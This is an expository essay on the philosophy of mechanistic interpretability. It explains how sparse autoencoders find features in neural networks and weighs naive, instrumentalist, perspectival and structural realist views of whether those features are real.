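# Perspectival, pragmatic and structural realism about neural network features

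## What features are and why their reality is disputed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights, not a programmer, so the network's builders do not know in advance what its middle stages do. Researchers describe those stages in terms of features. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as Arabic script, together with an internal pattern that goes with it. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers assume that networks encode the variables of their computation as features, that layers combine features into circuits, and that circuits implement algorithms which people can at least partly describe.

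These assumptions leave open whether features are parts of the network or a convenient way of describing it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked this question directly in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, and stayed agnostic. But they had found similar features in two separately trained models, which they took as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

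### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers. An activation is the list produced for one token at one place in the network, called a site. At a site with 512 neurons, each activation has 512 numbers, one per neuron, and is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads,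 the components that move information between tokens, are also polysemantic.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) names superposition as one possible cause. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more properties than that must let their directions overlap, so a reading along one direction picks up traces of the others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

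Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training that minimises this loss favours the mixed neuron.

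Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. To treat a feature as a direction is to claim that one fixed pattern across many neurons goes with one property of the input, and that the amount of the pattern in an activation tracks how strongly the property is present. An activation x is then approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and c is a constant offset. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts this way. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them. They find good support for the weak version and report that the strong version is false of some models.

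In this literature, "feature" can mean something inside the model or something in the input, and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which the same researchers use it both ways. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal pattern and "content" for what the pattern represents. The dispute is about whether the vehicle is real and whether its pairing with a content is a fact about the network, not about whether the content, such as Arabic script, exists.

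### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find candidate directions. They first run a large body of text through the model and record its activations at one site. Each recorded activation x then goes through an encoder and a decoder, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in essentially this form:

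encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets negative results to zero. The result f is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, which is active on an input when its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results to the offset c. The sum x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. The full set of columns is called the dictionary.

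Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to lower a loss averaged over all recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which S grows as more latents are active or as their values rise, and λ sets the weight of S. Often S is just the sum of the values. The penalty makes the problem solvable, because an activation has infinitely many exact decompositions when there are more directions than dimensions. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents on each input.

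The loss doesn't measure meaning or how the network later uses the activation. Researchers assign a latent its meaning afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Before training an SAE, the user must choose the dictionary size, the sparsity (set through λ or k), the training data, and the layer and place within it from which to take activations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. No single score settles these choices. Bricken and colleagues looked for one but found nothing satisfactory, so they used a combination of reconstruction error, how often latents fire, tests on toy models and their own inspection.

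An example from Leask and colleagues shows how the features a dictionary learns can depend on its size. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates two of them, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Let every direction have length 1, let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular, let the activation for a blue square be their sum, and let the penalty S be the sum of the latent values. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but S is 1 + 1 = 2 with six latents and √2, about 1.41, with nine. The loss is therefore lower for the dictionary of combinations, although by assumption the network represents colour and shape separately.

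### Naive realism and the strong feature hypothesis

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no equally good alternative set), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). Naive realism about features is the view that a network has a canonical set and that a good enough method would find it. The view is called naive because it is simple, which does not imply that it is wrong.

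Few researchers have explicitly defended the idea that a network has one true decomposition into features, but many have written as if it were true. Bricken and colleagues speak of a model's "true features" while staying agnostic about whether the idea is right, and Leask and colleagues credit them with the conjecture that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find such features. Williams and colleagues see the same hope in a review by Bereska and Gavves and in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase "carving neural networks at their joints." Williams and colleagues call the assumption the One True Decomposition and reject it, arguing that biology and neuroscience explain the same system through mechanisms at several levels, none of them privileged. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find canonical units but are unsure whether such units exist.

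The strong feature hypothesis is the more ambitious claim that every variable in the network's computation is a direction, and that each of these directions also has one meaning a person can understand. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation, and people could check a model for safety by going through the list.

Critics have raised several objections to the hypothesis. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept, since "greyhound" could be a separate concept or only a part or a variety of it. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a definite function in the program but corresponds to nothing in the input. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can also hold knowledge tacitly. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of the result of a search through thousands of continuations, in which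 case no single internal item represents the reason.

Some of these objections are more serious for naive realism than others. A naive realist can accept the counter and say that some canonical units are hard to understand. The greyhound is harder to accommodate because it threatens both uniqueness and indivisibility. Tacit knowledge threatens completeness, since part of what the network can do would not appear in any list of features.

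### Instrumentalism and constructive empiricism

Instrumentalism is the view that features are tools for prediction and control, and that nothing in the network need correspond to them. Instrumentalists accept that activations and weights exist, and that an edit along some direction changes the output. In a household budget, the payments are real and the headings help the family forecast and save, but it would be odd to ask which headings the money itself falls under. Instrumentalists think it is similarly odd to ask which dictionary of features is the network's own.

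The most careful relative of this view is constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, van Fraassen held that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it. Believing a theory means holding that it is true of unobservable things as well, which acceptance does not require. A scientist can therefore use a theory of electrons to explain and predict without believing that electrons exist.

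Instrumentalists reinterpret a theory so that its talk of unobservable things does not imply that such things exist. Van Fraassen instead read theories literally, as claims that are true or false, but held that science does not need to settle which. A researcher who applied his position to features could say "the model has an Arabic-script feature", mean it literally, and use the claim to plan experiments without judging whether it is true.

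Constructive empiricism needs some adjustment to apply to neural networks. Van Fraassen counted as observable only what people can perceive unaided, which excludes activations. The natural substitute is whatever a computer can record, namely activations and outputs, with and without edits. Empirical adequacy also requires fitting all the relevant phenomena, including those nobody has recorded yet, and not just the training data. Current dictionaries fall short of this. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. Even a constructive empiricist could accept such a dictionary only as an approximation.

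### The case for a position in between

The argument against naive realism starts from the fact that SAEs of different sizes, and even SAEs that differ only in random seed, learn different latents from the same activations. If several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, the activations do not establish any one of them as true. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory.

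The argument against instrumentalism starts from the experimental success of features. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its value is above 5. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed value during a list of numbers, the model's output changed in the way expected if the latent represents Arabic script. No single neuron behaves this way. The result matters because the SAE was trained only on the activations, never on the model's outputs, so training did not guarantee that the latent's effects would match what activates it. If the latent were a pure fiction, there would be no reason to expect this match.

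Both arguments are disputed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that rival dictionaries are not equally good. They assume that each activation is an exact weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the directions are distinct enough for their strengths to be recovered from the activation. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. From these assumptions they prove that no rival dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than K active features per input, and that any rival with fewer directions needs at least 2K active features on some input. A dictionary with the same number of directions and the same maximum of K active features must be the original list, possibly in another order.

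In the colour-and-shape example, blue and square always occurred at equal strength, but the proof assumes more variety. If blue has strength 1 and square strength 3, a single "blue square" latent can no longer rebuild the activation. The main question is therefore whether real activations are exact sparse sums with this much variety, which a proof cannot settle. Peng and colleagues concede that a reader could take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the assumptions. In their experiments on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had close matches in every larger SAE. This favours the theory, since arbitrary lists of features would not overlap so much, but it is not enough to establish a canonical list.

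Uniqueness weakens even within their theory when one feature never occurs without another, as jazz never occurs without music. Let a and b be the directions for music and jazz, and p and q their strengths. For any positive number λ,

pa + qb = (p + λq)a + q(b − λa)

so a second pair of directions gives the same activation. Both pairs are active on exactly the same inputs. What the evidence fixes here is when each feature is active, while the direction of the jazz feature stays open.

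One can also accept underdetermination but reject the conclusion drawn from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gideon Rosen observed that if present evidence cannot favour a theory's being true over its being empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all observable phenomena, then it also cannot favour empirical adequacy over fit with everything observed so far. Someone who gives up true features on this ground alone should therefore also give up empirically adequate dictionaries. A naive realist can add that today's dictionaries have large reconstruction errors and may disagree because the method is poor.

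The argument from success also has weak points. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations, so a good score is poor evidence that training found anything in the network. They also stress that the network need not use a latent just because people can describe it well, and they reserve the strongest claims for features that have been tested by editing them and measuring the change in behaviour. The Arabic latent passes that test, but Bricken and colleagues admit that they picked their examples for ease of analysis. The evidence therefore counts against the view that features are fictions only for some individually tested features, not for whole dictionaries.

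A constructive empiricist will reply that an account of features only needs to be empirically adequate to succeed. That seems insufficient for the Arabic latent, because the match between its causes and its effects still needs an explanation. The most modest explanation is that the latent's direction overlaps with some structure the network uses, which it can do without belonging to a unique and complete list of features.

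The positions between naive realism and instrumentalism differ over what that structure is and how much can be said about it. Perspectival realism holds that a feature description can be true of the network, but that its truth depends on the questions and methods of the people who offer it. Pluralism accepts several decompositions of the same activations as legitimate and denies that they all reduce to a single list. Pragmatists judge a feature by what it helps people predict or control, and do not require it to correspond to the network's own parts. Structural realism accepts the relations among activations, such as distances and angles, as real. It treats individual features as unknowable or, in what *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) calls eliminative structuralism, as nodes with no existence of their own. Effective realism counts a feature as real within a stated range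 of inputs, intervention sizes and levels of detail, without claiming that it is fundamental.

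## Perspectival realism about features

Perspectival realism began as a view about science in general. The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed an early version in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). He wanted a middle way between the idea that science describes the world as it is, from no point of view, and the idea that scientists merely construct facts. Michela Massimi developed a different version in *Perspectival Realism* (2022).

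### Giere's comparison with colour vision

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* explains that Giere models scientific knowledge on colour vision. What a person sees depends on both the scene and their visual system. Human eyes respond only to certain wavelengths of light, and an animal with different receptors sees the same scene differently. Both experiences are responses to something real, but neither shows how the scene looks apart from any visual system.

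Giere extends the comparison to instruments. A CAT scanner uses X-rays and shows the structure of a brain, while a PET scanner detects gamma rays and shows its activity. He then extends it to theories, which he takes to be models that represent selected aspects of a target for some purpose. He thinks scientists should claim only that such a model is similar to its target in the respects that matter for that purpose, not that it is true. He also writes, "For a perspectivist, truth claims are always relative to a perspective," a passage that Chakravartty (2010) quotes and attacks in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*.

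An SAE resembles an eye in that its latents depend on both the activations and how the SAE works. The resemblance is weaker in that a researcher can easily change the size of an SAE's dictionary, whereas people cannot choose their receptors. It is unclear why changing the dictionary size should count as taking up a new perspective.

### Massimi's models of what is possible

In her book, Massimi defines a scientific perspective as the set of practices of one scientific community at one time, according to a review by the philosopher Angela Potochnik. A perspective includes the community's knowledge claims, the experimental and theoretical resources behind them, and the principles that justify relying on those resources.

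Models serve these communities as "inferential blueprints". Scientists with different perspectives can use the same model to draw and correct inferences, just as builders with different jobs can work from the same blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimi denies that a perspectival model must match its target part by part. Scientists can use such a model to learn what is possible, impossible or necessary for the target. They can therefore learn something about what the target can do from each of two models that would contradict each other as pictures.

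Massimi's account is realist about phenomena, which she defines as stable events that people can infer from several kinds of data and by several routes. She calls this inferability modal robustness. The stability belongs to the world, but the history of scientists' inquiries partly determines which stable events they pick out and how they group them.

On this account, the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied would be a phenomenon if the link between the script, the direction and the model's output were stable, and if researchers found the feature using different methods. A dictionary that contains the feature supports conditional claims, for example that Arabic characters would become more likely if activation along this direction increased.

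### Standpoints in discovery, justification and truth

The word "perspectival" can express three claims. The mildest is that people always reach knowledge from some standpoint, with particular instruments and concepts. A stronger claim is that a person's justification for a belief depends on a standpoint. The strongest is that the truth of the belief depends on a standpoint.

Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, uses J. J. Thomson's 1897 experiments on cathode rays, the glowing beams inside an evacuated glass tube, to separate justification from truth. Thomson needed a tube, a magnet and an electrometer to discover that the rays carry negative charge. To be justified in believing it, he also needed beliefs about his equipment, such as that the electrometer was not faulty and that the displaced glow on the glass showed how far the rays had bent. But the charge of the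 rays did not depend on his beliefs or his equipment. Massimi therefore accepts that discovery and justification are perspectival, but holds that what makes a belief true is not. Giere's remark about truth claims goes further than Massimi's position.

The same distinction applies to features. Bricken and colleagues discovered the Arabic latent with an SAE, and their editing experiments justify belief in it, given what they know about the method. Neither the discovery nor the justification implies the much stronger claim that the network has an Arabic-script feature for people who use one dictionary but not for people who use another. Williams and colleagues argue that the most important level of description depends largely on researchers' goals, but this is a claim about a description's importance, not about whether it is true.

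### What a perspective on a network consists of

Massimi's definition of a perspective is too broad for comparing dictionaries, since under it nearly everyone who trains SAEs today would share one perspective. A narrower definition has five parts: the question a researcher wants to answer, the level of detail the answer needs, the dataset, the method, and the method's settings. For the Arabic latent, the question might be what makes the model predict Arabic characters. The level of detail is the script rather than the dialect, and the dataset is text like the model's training text. The method is an SAE, and its settings are dictionary size, sparsity and layer.

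Let a feature F be a direction d paired with a property of the input. The claim "this network has feature F relative to perspective P" can then have these truth conditions:

1. Recovery: the method, with its settings, returns a direction close to d when a researcher applies it to the network's activations on the dataset.
2. Match: on fresh inputs of the same kind, the strength along d tracks the property as accurately as the level of detail requires.
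3. Effect: edits along d change the behaviour in question by roughly the predicted amount, and edits of the same size along random directions do not.

Whether each condition is true doesn't depend on who considers it, so a claim about a feature can mention a perspective without being true only for those who share it. The method and its settings appear only in the recovery condition. If an SAE and a very different method both returned d, it would be strange to say that the network had two features. Recovery is better understood as part of how people discover and justify the claim, and match and effect as the claim's content. The question, the level of detail and the dataset still help determine what the claim means, because they fix the behaviour, the degree of accuracy and the inputs, respectively.

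Recovery alone is also weak evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training an SAE supports only the claim that its directions form a sparse basis with low reconstruction error on the training data. Showing that a description predicts when a latent is active on held-out text supports a stronger claim, but does not establish that the latent affects anything.

### Connecting dictionary size to an interest

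Nobody wants a particular number of latents, such as 16,384, for its own sake, and doubling the number does not by itself reflect a new interest. If every setting counted as a perspective, "true from a perspective" would mean little more than "produced by some program".

In other sciences, people know how an instrument's settings relate to what they want to see. Chakravartty mentions a type of electron microscope that resolves surfaces to about 0.1 nanometres sideways and 0.01 nanometres in depth, with anything finer appearing smudged. A scientist can work out whether such an instrument will show a structure of a given size. SAEs have no comparable rule. In the colour-and-shape example from Leask and colleagues, the larger dictionary revealed only combinations of colour and shape, not finer colours or finer shapes.

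To connect dictionary size with interest, a researcher would first have to state the question, including which distinctions matter and how much error is tolerable. The researcher would then train dictionaries of many sizes and find the smallest one whose features meet the match and effect conditions for that question. The important test is to repeat this for a second question that needs finer distinctions. If dictionary size stands for level of detail, the second question should require a larger dictionary, and the relation should be regular enough for other researchers to predict it on other networks. If one size served every question best, or if the required sizes followed no order, dictionary size would be a tuning parameter like any other, and the differences between dictionaries would reflect SAEs more than anyone's perspective. It is an empirical question whether feature splitting,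 in which several more specific latents replace one latent, is regular in this way.

### Chakravartty's dilemma

Anjan Chakravartty, a defender of scientific realism, argues that perspectivism is either ordinary realism or a form of relativism. His argument has five steps.

1. Everyone agrees that people observe and model things from a standpoint. A tall man looks small from far away, but he has a height that helps to explain how he looks from each distance.
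2. Perspectivism is therefore a distinctive position only if it adds that people know perspectival facts alone, meaning propositions that are true only relative to a perspective.
3. There are two possible reasons for this limit. Either non-perspectival facts exist but lie beyond our reach, or there are none.
4. They do not lie beyond our reach. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already saturated with salt, and both facts hold from every perspective. In the same way, how a system affects a given detector is a fact for everyone, including people who use other detectors.
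5. If there were no non-perspectival facts and every successful model were true in its own perspective, reality would contain contradictions. Physicists model water as a continuous medium to explain waves and as a collection of particles to explain diffusion, so water would have to be both.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Scientists often discover dispositions, which are ways a thing behaves under particular conditions, and a thing can have many dispositions without contradiction. Models that seem to conflict may describe how the same thing behaves in different circumstances. On this reading, the question "What is water?" has many true answers, and which one is relevant depends on the circumstances.

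For features, the first horn of the dilemma is that the claim "relative to this perspective, the network has an Arabic-script feature" reduces to a fact about how the network behaves when researchers apply certain inputs, methods and edits. The truth conditions above have this form. The second horn is that the network really has one set of features for the user of a small dictionary and another for the user of a large one, even where the two descriptions contradict each other about the same activations.

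The first horn is harder to avoid for neural networks than in physics. Chakravartty distinguishes dispositional facts from the categorical facts that explain them, such as the molecular structure that explains why salt dissolves. He allows that we can know a disposition without knowing what underlies it, and gives the varied behaviour of light as an example. For a network, all the underlying facts are available, so it is hard to argue that the non-perspectival facts are out of reach. Anyone with the weights, the inputs and the SAE's code, including its random seed, can in principle compute what the SAE will return and what each edit will do.

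This does less damage to perspectival realism than it first appears, because Chakravartty's realism does not imply that a network has a canonical set of features. One molecular account explains salt's many dispositions. The corresponding account for a network is the arithmetic of its weights and activations, which is complete but is not a list of features. A naive realist needs a further argument to get from that arithmetic to a unique list. The perspectival realist can therefore accept the first horn, give up any special notion of truth, and still deny the naive realist's claim that the true feature claims add up to one privileged decomposition.

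### How well the replies carry over to networks

Massimi replies that the perspective enters through justification. She imagines a physicist who reads a charge from an electrometer, concludes that the reading is correct, repeats this many times and infers that the electrometer is reliable. The inference is circular because the only evidence for each reading was the electrometer itself. To avoid this circularity, the physicist must rely on other beliefs, such as beliefs about calibration and wiring, which belong to a perspective. Massimi objects to one natural way of completing Chakravartty's account, not to his claim that dispositions are real.

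Circular reasoning is a real danger in interpretability. A researcher may trust an SAE because its latents look meaningful, and then believe that the latents are real features because a trustworthy SAE found them. Researchers have better ways to avoid this circle with a network than with an electrometer, because they can build a small network with known variables, check whether the SAE recovers them, and edit activations at will. They must still judge whether the small network is like a large language model in the relevant ways, because otherwise success on one shows little about the other.

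Massimi's reply therefore applies to features too, but it supports only the modest claim that justification depends on background beliefs. A naive realist can accept that and still expect one canonical list of features. Thomson's case also shows that a well-supported belief can include a mistake about what kind of thing it describes. He was right that the rays consisted of negatively charged particles, but he denied that they were electrons because he thought electrons were immaterial structures in the ether. A researcher could similarly be right about how a direction behaves and wrong to assume that every feature must be a direction.

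Massimi later replied that models are meant to explore possibilities rather than copy their targets, so their disagreements as copies do not matter. Her examples in *Perspectival Modeling* (2022) come from the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists use models in this way. In a neural network, researchers can often settle what is possible by editing the network and running it. This makes modal claims about features unusually easy to test, but also hard to distinguish from claims about Chakravartty's dispositional facts.

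Perspectival realism remains distinctive in demanding robustness, meaning that several perspectives should support the same inference. This is a useful standard for features, but agreement between dictionaries of different sizes does little to meet it. The dictionaries share a training objective, a set of assumptions and often the same activations, so their agreement resembles repeated readings from one instrument. The overlap that Peng and colleagues found between SAEs of different sizes is evidence of this limited kind. Agreement between an SAE and a method that uses labelled examples or edits would be stronger evidence. Potochnik raises a similar doubt about science generally. She asks whether Massimi's examples of negotiation between perspectives really take place within partly shared ones. If so, the differences in perspective may not be what produces the knowledge.

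The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that critics overlook the role of interaction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she prefers to compare scientific investigation to touch, because people explore by touch when they handle things, and she holds that investigation likewise changes the world. This point fits editing experiments, which put a network into states it might never reach by itself, but it fits recording activations badly, since a computer can copy an activation without altering it.

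Hasok Chang concedes more to relativism. He argues that people have access to the world only through concepts, that several conceptual frameworks may each give a true account, and that no method outside all frameworks can decide between them. His argument is much weaker for neural networks, because people who disagree about features still share a precise description of the activations and weights. They can state any dictionary in those terms and compute what follows from it. They may still disagree about which properties of the input deserve a name.

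A weaker dependence on perspective remains. Joshi and colleagues argue that what an investigator can identify depends on the interactions available. Someone who can only look at and weigh two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, cannot distinguish them, but a magnet reveals the difference. Until someone uses a magnet, the hypotheses that a filing is magnetised and that it is not belong to one equivalence class, meaning that investigators cannot distinguish them using the evidence they have. But the magnetised filing was magnetised before anyone tested it, so the example supports the claim that discovery and justification depend on perspective, but not that truth does.

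### A good carving and a gerrymandered one

If every way of dividing activations into features were real from some perspective, calling a feature real would convey nothing. Perspectival realists therefore need to say what would make a division wrong. A useful test is to compare a good division with a gerrymandered one, whose boundaries someone has drawn to fit the recorded cases.

Suppose a researcher records activations for Arabic news and Arabic poetry. Let a be the direction for Arabic script and r the direction for register, where a and r are perpendicular unit vectors. Every news activation is a + 0.3r and every poetry activation is a − 0.3r. The good carving has one latent for news and one for poetry, with directions that match these two activations.

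For the gerrymandered carving, the researcher tosses a coin for each recorded token and uses four latents: news-heads, news-tails, poetry-heads and poetry-tails. The two news latents have the same direction, as do the two poetry latents. A lookup table records which latent to activate for each token. Both carvings rebuild every recorded activation exactly, using one active latent per token with a value of √1.09, about 1.04. An SAE's loss would therefore be the same for both, and the gerrymandered carving might look like a more detailed view of the data.

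The heads and tails carving fails on everything except the recorded data. If the researcher tosses the coin for fresh tokens, the heads and tails latents can match the result only by chance, about half the time. Replacing news-heads with news-tails leaves the activation unchanged, so it cannot affect the output. Replacing the news latent with the poetry latent changes the activation by −0.6r, which alters the output if later layers use register. If later layers ignored register, the news and poetry carving would also fail the effect condition, even though an observer could still tell news from poetry from the activations.

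The coin-toss carving fails from every perspective. Even a researcher who cared only about the coin tosses would get wrong answers on new tokens. The lookup table does return the carving's latents, so the carving would pass if recovery were enough, which is another reason to require match and effect. Researchers can choose among the carvings that meet the conditions according to their interests, but those interests do not affect whether a carving's predictions are true.

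A harder case is a carving that mixes the two good directions. Let u = (a + r)/√2 and v = (a − r)/√2. For any strengths p and q,

pa + qr = ((p + q)/√2)u + ((p − q)/√2)v

so u and v rebuild every activation in the plane of a and r, including new ones. Suppose someone labels u "Arabic script" and removes it from a news activation. What remains is 0.35a − 0.35r. About a third of the script component is still there, and the register component has changed sign, from news to poetry. The label is wrong, and the edit shows it.

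But if someone describes u accurately, as the sum of the script and register strengths divided by √2, every prediction is correct. The truth conditions therefore allow this description, though it is awkward, and a perspectival realist can accept it as one more true description. Preferring a and r requires a further reason, perhaps that they are more useful, that they need fewer active latents on typical inputs, or that later layers read them separately. Structural realists instead refuse to choose and treat as real only what stays the same under such changes of description.

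## How features split as the dictionary grows

If dictionary size sets a level of detail, a larger dictionary should contain finer versions of the latents in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

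### The base64 latents and three ways to read them

Together the three latents seemed to cover the same tokens as the original one. One fired preferentially on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent also affected the model's output differently, raising the probability of digits much less than the letter latent did. The researchers attribute this to tokenization, which combines neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit rarely comes next.

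Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would find a model's true features, and that smaller dictionaries cover the same ground less specifically. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues report that one of these dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary did not represent. Peng and colleagues also cite from this work a smaller dictionary with a broad San Francisco latent, and a larger one with more specific latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, which had similar directions.

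There are at least three ways to read such findings. Dictionaries of different sizes may describe one structure at different levels of detail, as maps do at different scales. Perspectival realists need this reading. The splits may instead be artefacts of the sparsity penalty and appear whatever the network represents. Or larger dictionaries may be getting closer to a final list of features, as naive realists expect.

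The digit latent counts against a purely artefactual reading. The SAE was never trained on the model's outputs, yet its finer latents matched a real difference in the model's predictions. But Bricken and colleagues also found that latents at one dictionary size can both split and merge to form the latents at the next. Merging fits the map comparison poorly, because a more detailed map does not combine two towns that a coarser map shows separately.

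### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared sizes more systematically. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Stitching moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error when added is called a novel latent, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A latent that raises the error is called a reconstruction latent. It duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary, so it should replace its counterparts there instead of joining them.

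Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both values after exploring the data, so the exact boundary between the two kinds of latent is partly a convention.

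In their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (about 43%) were novel relative to the smallest dictionary. Adding them all to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

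Novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. These latents fit the progress reading well, because a growing list should gain new entries as well as refine old ones. They are harder to describe as zooming in, since the "make sure" latent is not a finer version of any latent in the smaller dictionary.

The researchers swapped reconstruction latents by linking every pair of latents above the threshold and exchanging whole linked groups. Adding novel latents raised the average number of active latents, and swapping groups usually lowered it. They alternated the two steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. They report that both steps reduced the error on average, although they write in an appendix caption that swaps generally increase it. The benefit of adding novel latents is therefore clearer than that of swapping.

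### Why the penalty rewards combinations

Some reconstruction latents each closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine those latents. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations because they can reduce summed activation. In the colour-and-shape example, a blue square has a summed activation of 2 with the six separate latents and about 1.41 with the nine combined ones.

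More generally, if colour has strength p and shape has strength q along perpendicular directions, the penalty is p + q for separate latents and √(p² + q²) for a combined latent. The second is smaller whenever p and q are both positive, because the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together.

Even a dictionary with room for both kinds of latent may use only the combinations. With fifteen latents, it could hold all six simple latents and all nine combinations, but if every input has one colour and one shape at equal strength, the loss is lowest when the six simple latents stay inactive.

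Varying the strengths helps only while the dictionary is small. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 3, the sparsity penalty is 4 with separate latents and √10, about 3.16, with a single latent aligned with that mixture. The single latent suits only inputs with the same ratio of blue to square. A small dictionary doesn't have room for a latent for every ratio, but a very large one may.

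A "blue square" latent is narrower than a "blue" latent, but it doesn't pick out a finer shade of colour or a more specific shape. Narrower latents in larger dictionaries are therefore weak evidence for the zoom reading.

### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

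The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities. Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing.

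The meta-latents also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that large and small dictionaries share structure.

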